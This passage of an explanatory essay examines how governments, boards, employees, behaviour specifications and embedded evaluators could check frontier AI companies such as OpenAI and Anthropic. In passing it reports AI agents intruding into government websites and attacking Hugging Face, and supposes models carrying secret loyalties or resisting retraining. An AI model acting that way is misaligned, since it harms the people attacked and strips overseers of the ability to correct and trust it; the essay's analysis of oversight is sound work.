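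The dispute is weaker evidence about whether a government could stop dangerous AI development, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI. It also shows why some people do not want the government to win every such dispute. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. If he is right, a private company was protecting citizens from the state. But nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might use the same freedom to veto a military operation that the public supported.

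### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei would rather give the government a specific power over dangerous models than leave it to improvise with procurement rules. In June 2026 he compared frontier AI to aircraft, which need the aviation regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

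Anthropic's draft bill sets thresholds for government intervention. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects that the government could intervene only over a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and concludes that Anthropic would permit smaller massacres. This is an unfair reading of the law, since homicide and negligence laws would still apply below the threshold. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. But a regulator would have to forecast how many people a model might harm, and a company could dispute any forecast near the threshold.

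By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover more of what AI companies do internally. The June plan concentrated on the release of models. The November plan's embedded evaluators, 60-to-90-day wait and limits on training also cover models that a company may never sell, so the plan is much better suited to the danger of a company gaining a secret lead.

His support for letting states go further than the federal law is also new. The framework Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay would have let states regulate matters such as child safety, but not the safety functions that the federal law covered.

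Any power to block models could be misused. During the Pentagon dispute in February, an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have used such a power to declare the company's next model unsafe. Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four risks and adding protections against political favouritism. Those protections would need to be strong, because judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the Washington court did. An independent agency whose members serve fixed terms and publish their reasons would be harder to misuse than an official whom the president can fire, but it might be slower in an emergency.

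### Nationalisation and weaker forms of state control

Nationalisation would go much further than regulation, because the government would own the companies or run them directly. Ackerman argues that a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few oligarchs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the arrangement to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin than outright public ownership.

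The president probably could not nationalise a company without Congress. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Even if Congress passed a law, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners a fair price. Anthropic's offering price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

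Forms of control weaker than full state ownership cost much less. The US government can license developers, write conditions into defence contracts or take a minority stake, as it did when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It can also demand a *golden share*, which carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto a training run or the transfer of a model abroad without having to manage the company's engineers.

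Public ownership could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by ending the race between American companies. A single national project could use more of its lead to work on safety, though Chinese developers would still be only months behind. But it might lose many of the people who know how to build the models if they did not want to work for the government.

Its great disadvantage is that it would move concentrated power to the executive branch. The president already commands the army and the police. LawAI describes AI systems that could gather information, investigate suspects and coordinate government departments. With such systems, a president would need far fewer officials who might object. Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders. The U.S. Steel share is a small example of the same problem, because its powers belong to President Trump while he is in office and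 pass to government departments only afterwards.

Supporters of nationalisation can reply that voters can remove a president but not the founders of a company. That advantage depends on fair elections, which an executive with unmatched AI could undermine. Public ownership could also worsen gradual disempowerment, since a state that earned its income from its own AI would depend even less on taxpayers than one that taxed private companies.

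Much therefore depends on who inside the state gets control. Congress could put a national AI project under an independent board, require congressional consent for major uses, and give courts and auditors access to the logs. A golden share or a power to block models gives the executive less power to abuse than full ownership does, so it seems the better choice while several companies are closely matched. If one company pulled so far ahead that no regulator could restrain it, the case for taking it over would be stronger, but whoever controlled it would also gain more power.

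### What a government needs in order to act

Officials can make little use of legal powers if they do not know what a company's best model can do, and this lack of knowledge is currently the most serious weakness. According to Görgen, OpenAI missed its agents' intrusions into two American government websites, and when it later published a list of incidents alongside its own reporting protocol, it left out the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a standards body that would define how companies report incidents. Warner's bill would require access 45 days before a release, but a company would not have to provide access to a model it never released.

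A government could model its oversight of AI companies on how it supervises banks. American examiners work full-time inside the largest banks, see confidential records and face prosecution if they leak them. Examiners at an AI company could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because the law would bar them from passing it to competitors. The executive would also have to share enough information with the legislature. In October, Democrats in Congress were still asking the White House about an AI framework that it had kept secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

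Governments are doing somewhat better on expertise. The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, have measured how well frontier models carry out cyberattacks and how far Chinese models lag behind. OpenAI's plan for governing AI would make CAISI the US government's leading centre for evaluating frontier models and measuring self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan presents its obligations as a list, although they have to be met in order and the most important ones depend on steps the plan leaves out. For example, a law cannot usefully require a company to pass a severe-risk test until someone has developed a reliable one.

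A government could afford a hundred specialists to assess AI companies, even if it had to pay them far more than other officials. The ordinary federal pay scale ends at just under $200,000 a year, while AI companies offer the best researchers many millions, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people. It would be harder to hire people who understood the newest training methods and had no shares in the companies that invented them.

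Officials also need advice and software that the company under investigation does not control. For now the US government has this independence, since it can buy from several developers or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline gives a rough idea of how hard it is to switch. Six months is manageable when another company's model is nearly as good, but it would be a long time to depend on a company that was resisting the government. The problem will grow as agencies use AI for more of their work. On the day of the accord, Trump also unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services. Besides keeping a second supplier, an agency can keep some staff who can do the work without AI, though this may look wasteful until it needs them.

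Time may be the hardest of these needs to meet. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for models like it. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may write bad rules if they act too early and may no longer be able to govern the technology if they act too late.

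Legislators can avoid some delay by agreeing on a response in advance. A law could require a developer to stop using a model for research once it scores above a limit on a test, until an agency has examined it. Even if Congress took two years to write the law, the agency could then act within a day. Courts can also move quickly. Judge Lin restrained the government 17 days after Anthropic sued. But a law like this would require somebody to design the test before the dangerous model exists, and companies would have a strong incentive to train models that scored just below the limit.

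A government that stops its own companies also has to consider what happens abroad. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The Institute for Progress recommends using the two countries' existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. Without verification, a president who ordered American developers to pause would have to trust that Chinese developers were not using the time to catch up, and American companies would cite that risk when they asked for the order to be lifted.

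## Whether boards, charters and employees would keep AI companies in check

Directors and employees can learn about a dangerous model on the day their company starts using it, long before a regulator hears of it. They can also act without a new law or a court case. Anthropic and OpenAI each set up an unusual legal structure so that someone inside the company could put safety ahead of profit.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

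Both companies are *public benefit corporations*, a type of company under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company work for its stockholders and must generally get the best price they can when selling control of it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit stated in its charter. The benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

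The public benefit corporation form allows directors to be careful but hardly forces them to be. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to accept, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed his likely effect on public debate.

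If directors choose profit instead, a court will seldom stop them. Their decision only has to be informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. Its directors had let two lenders convert debt into as much as 85% of the company at a low price. The stockholders lost partly because they complained only about money, which is one of several interests that directors must balance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). Directors who approved a risky AI model could defend their decision in the same way, by pointing to a memo about the model's benefits for medicine.

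Only stockholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's offering price would be worth $30 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue the directors for neglecting humanity, but also for spending too much on safety.

### Who can overrule whom

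OpenAI and Anthropic each added a second body above the company's board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the directors | The OpenAI Foundation picks all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks a majority, and the founders' special share normally decides the rest |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation | The trust can remove the directors it picks |
| Who picks the overseers | The Foundation's directors choose new directors | The trustees choose new trustees |
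| Who can sue over the mission | Two state attorneys general, and stockholders | Stockholders |
| Effect of selling shares to the public | The Foundation keeps its power unless it agrees to give it up | Ordinary shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote |

On paper, OpenAI's directors have the stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). It requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement on its own, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

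The Foundation's weakness is that all its directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sit on the company's board. To check the company, they would have to overrule themselves, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Sam Altman. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named one, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

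In Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and met no resistance. That is evidence of the committee's power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

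The committee may be less able to catch problems before a release. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. On 27 June, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by agents to the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee.

OpenAI's planned listing will not dilute the Foundation's right to choose directors, but it may give the company a reason to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general. An expert told Fortune (2026) they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for looser terms to sell shares at a better price.

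Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its power depends on the directors it chooses.

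The trust has not always used that power promptly. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The trust could have restored its majority at any time.

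Lichtenberg reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the special share, and that its votes follow those of the ordinary shares if the founders cannot agree. A serious split among them would therefore give outside investors a say. The founders also help choose who oversees them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates directors, which stock-exchange rules allow because the trust controls the board.

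It is less clear how securely the trust holds its power. Before the listing, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. The company's charter contains no such rule, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. A similar alliance between the chief executive and staff has already defeated the board at OpenAI.

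### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the board's six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The nonprofit controlled the business, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

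Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI laboratory, and it offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Many employees also had money at stake, because they hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

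The board gave in within five days. Altman came back as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft had the money and chips to hire them. The directors also hurt their case by barely explaining the decision. Toner said months later that Altman had withheld information and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. More employees might have sided with the board if it had told them this at the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that real power in an AI company matches its governing documents.

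The crisis led OpenAI to restructure. The Foundation can now delay a model without dismissing the chief executive, and a delay would give employees much less reason to revolt. The attorneys general must also get advance notice of major changes to its control. But Altman sits on both boards, and OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, almost 15 times as much as in 2023. Employees and investors would have far more to lose from another fight, as would the Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. The White House accord also relies on independent directors to make companies fix problems, and those directors could face the same pressure.

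### Employees who object

Employees used their power to bring Altman back, but they could also use it to demand caution. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and Altman both supported a slower pace in September. The letter may have influenced them, but the attack may have too. A petition to the government also puts much less pressure on an employer than 700 employees threatening to leave.

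Some employees have left AI companies and criticized them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

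Resigning can warn the public and deprive a company of skilled people, but it can also leave the company with a less cautious staff. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous model. If half of those 300 resign and only a tenth of their replacements share their views, the number who would refuse falls to 165. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed despite putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Staying helps only if managers listen. Employees had warned OpenAI about poor monitoring months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

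An employee who stays can also report a danger to the authorities. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The new protection does not cover other employees or disclosures to journalists. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public.

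Automating AI research will eventually weaken the threat to quit. If half of a company's researchers walk out, the company loses 45% of its research when people do 90% of the work, but only 5% when AI does 90% of it. In the meantime, the threat may become stronger. As METR found at Anthropic, AI still needs human help with the most important parts of training, so a few dozen people with the right skills might be able to delay a project that relied on thousands of AI agents. Employees who want to set conditions on how their company automates research therefore have more leverage now than they are likely to have later.

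### Rules inside the AI itself

If AI systems replace employees, developers could train them to refuse orders that a conscientious employee would refuse. Cotra wants companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company. If a chief executive told such a model to hide a training run from inspectors who had a legal right to know about it, every copy of the model would refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen".

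A company can set out such rules in a *behaviour specification*, a document that describes how its models should act and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution, instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can test whether a model follows published rules, so a company that quietly changed its model's loyalties would risk exposure.

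But obeying the law is not enough if the law has gaps. There may be no law against an executive giving a model a secret loyalty, so Forethought also wants AI research systems to refuse to help with that or with any attempt to get around security. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law, and the model would then obey the new one.

A model that can refuse its developer's orders may also be harder to correct. If engineers found a dangerous flaw, the model might resist retraining because it judged the retraining illegal. A developer could reduce this danger by training the model to refuse to take part in what it considers a crime, but never to resist being shut down or retrained. But an executive who controlled the retraining could then train the model to stop refusing. Developers also make versions for testing that lack the usual safeguards, and a plotter could use one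 of those.

Companies therefore need rules that stop anyone from changing a model alone. They could require two people to approve each training run, and they could record every change in a log that neither person can edit. A second approver offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss them, so that person could work for an outside auditor or, in OpenAI's case, for its Foundation. The auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

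A fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the model when the auditor approved it. Auditors would still have to inspect the training data and the model's internals, because talking to a model rarely exposed a loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's tests.

### What embedded evaluators can see and say

Outside evaluators who work at the company could make these checks while a model is still in training. In September Amodei offered them "ongoing, employee-like access" to assess training processes as well as finished models, verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could notice if the company skipped a test or started using a model before its 14-day wait was over.

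An evaluator's agreement with the company determines what the evaluator can tell outsiders. Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact METR's findings. Under the same terms, an evaluator who found an urgent danger might be able to say publicly that something was wrong but not what it was. A bank examiner can report the details to a regulator without publishing them.

Karpf objects that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects embedded evaluators to fail without that threat. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, so an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one. If the company or its funders pay evaluators competitive salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's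 books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's record only partly supports him. In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Days later, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR may have had some influence on that statement even though it could not fine anyone. But disclosing the acceleration did Anthropic little harm, and its shares still sold at a very high price.

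Karpf's objection matters more when an evaluator's findings would cost the company billions, for example by delaying a new model for six months. The company could ignore the findings, or end the arrangement and invite a more agreeable evaluator. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would remove the second option. To keep companies from ignoring findings, Congress could require evaluators to report serious dangers to an agency that can halt training. It could also pay evaluators from a levy on all developers and bar them from joining a company for a few years after inspecting it.
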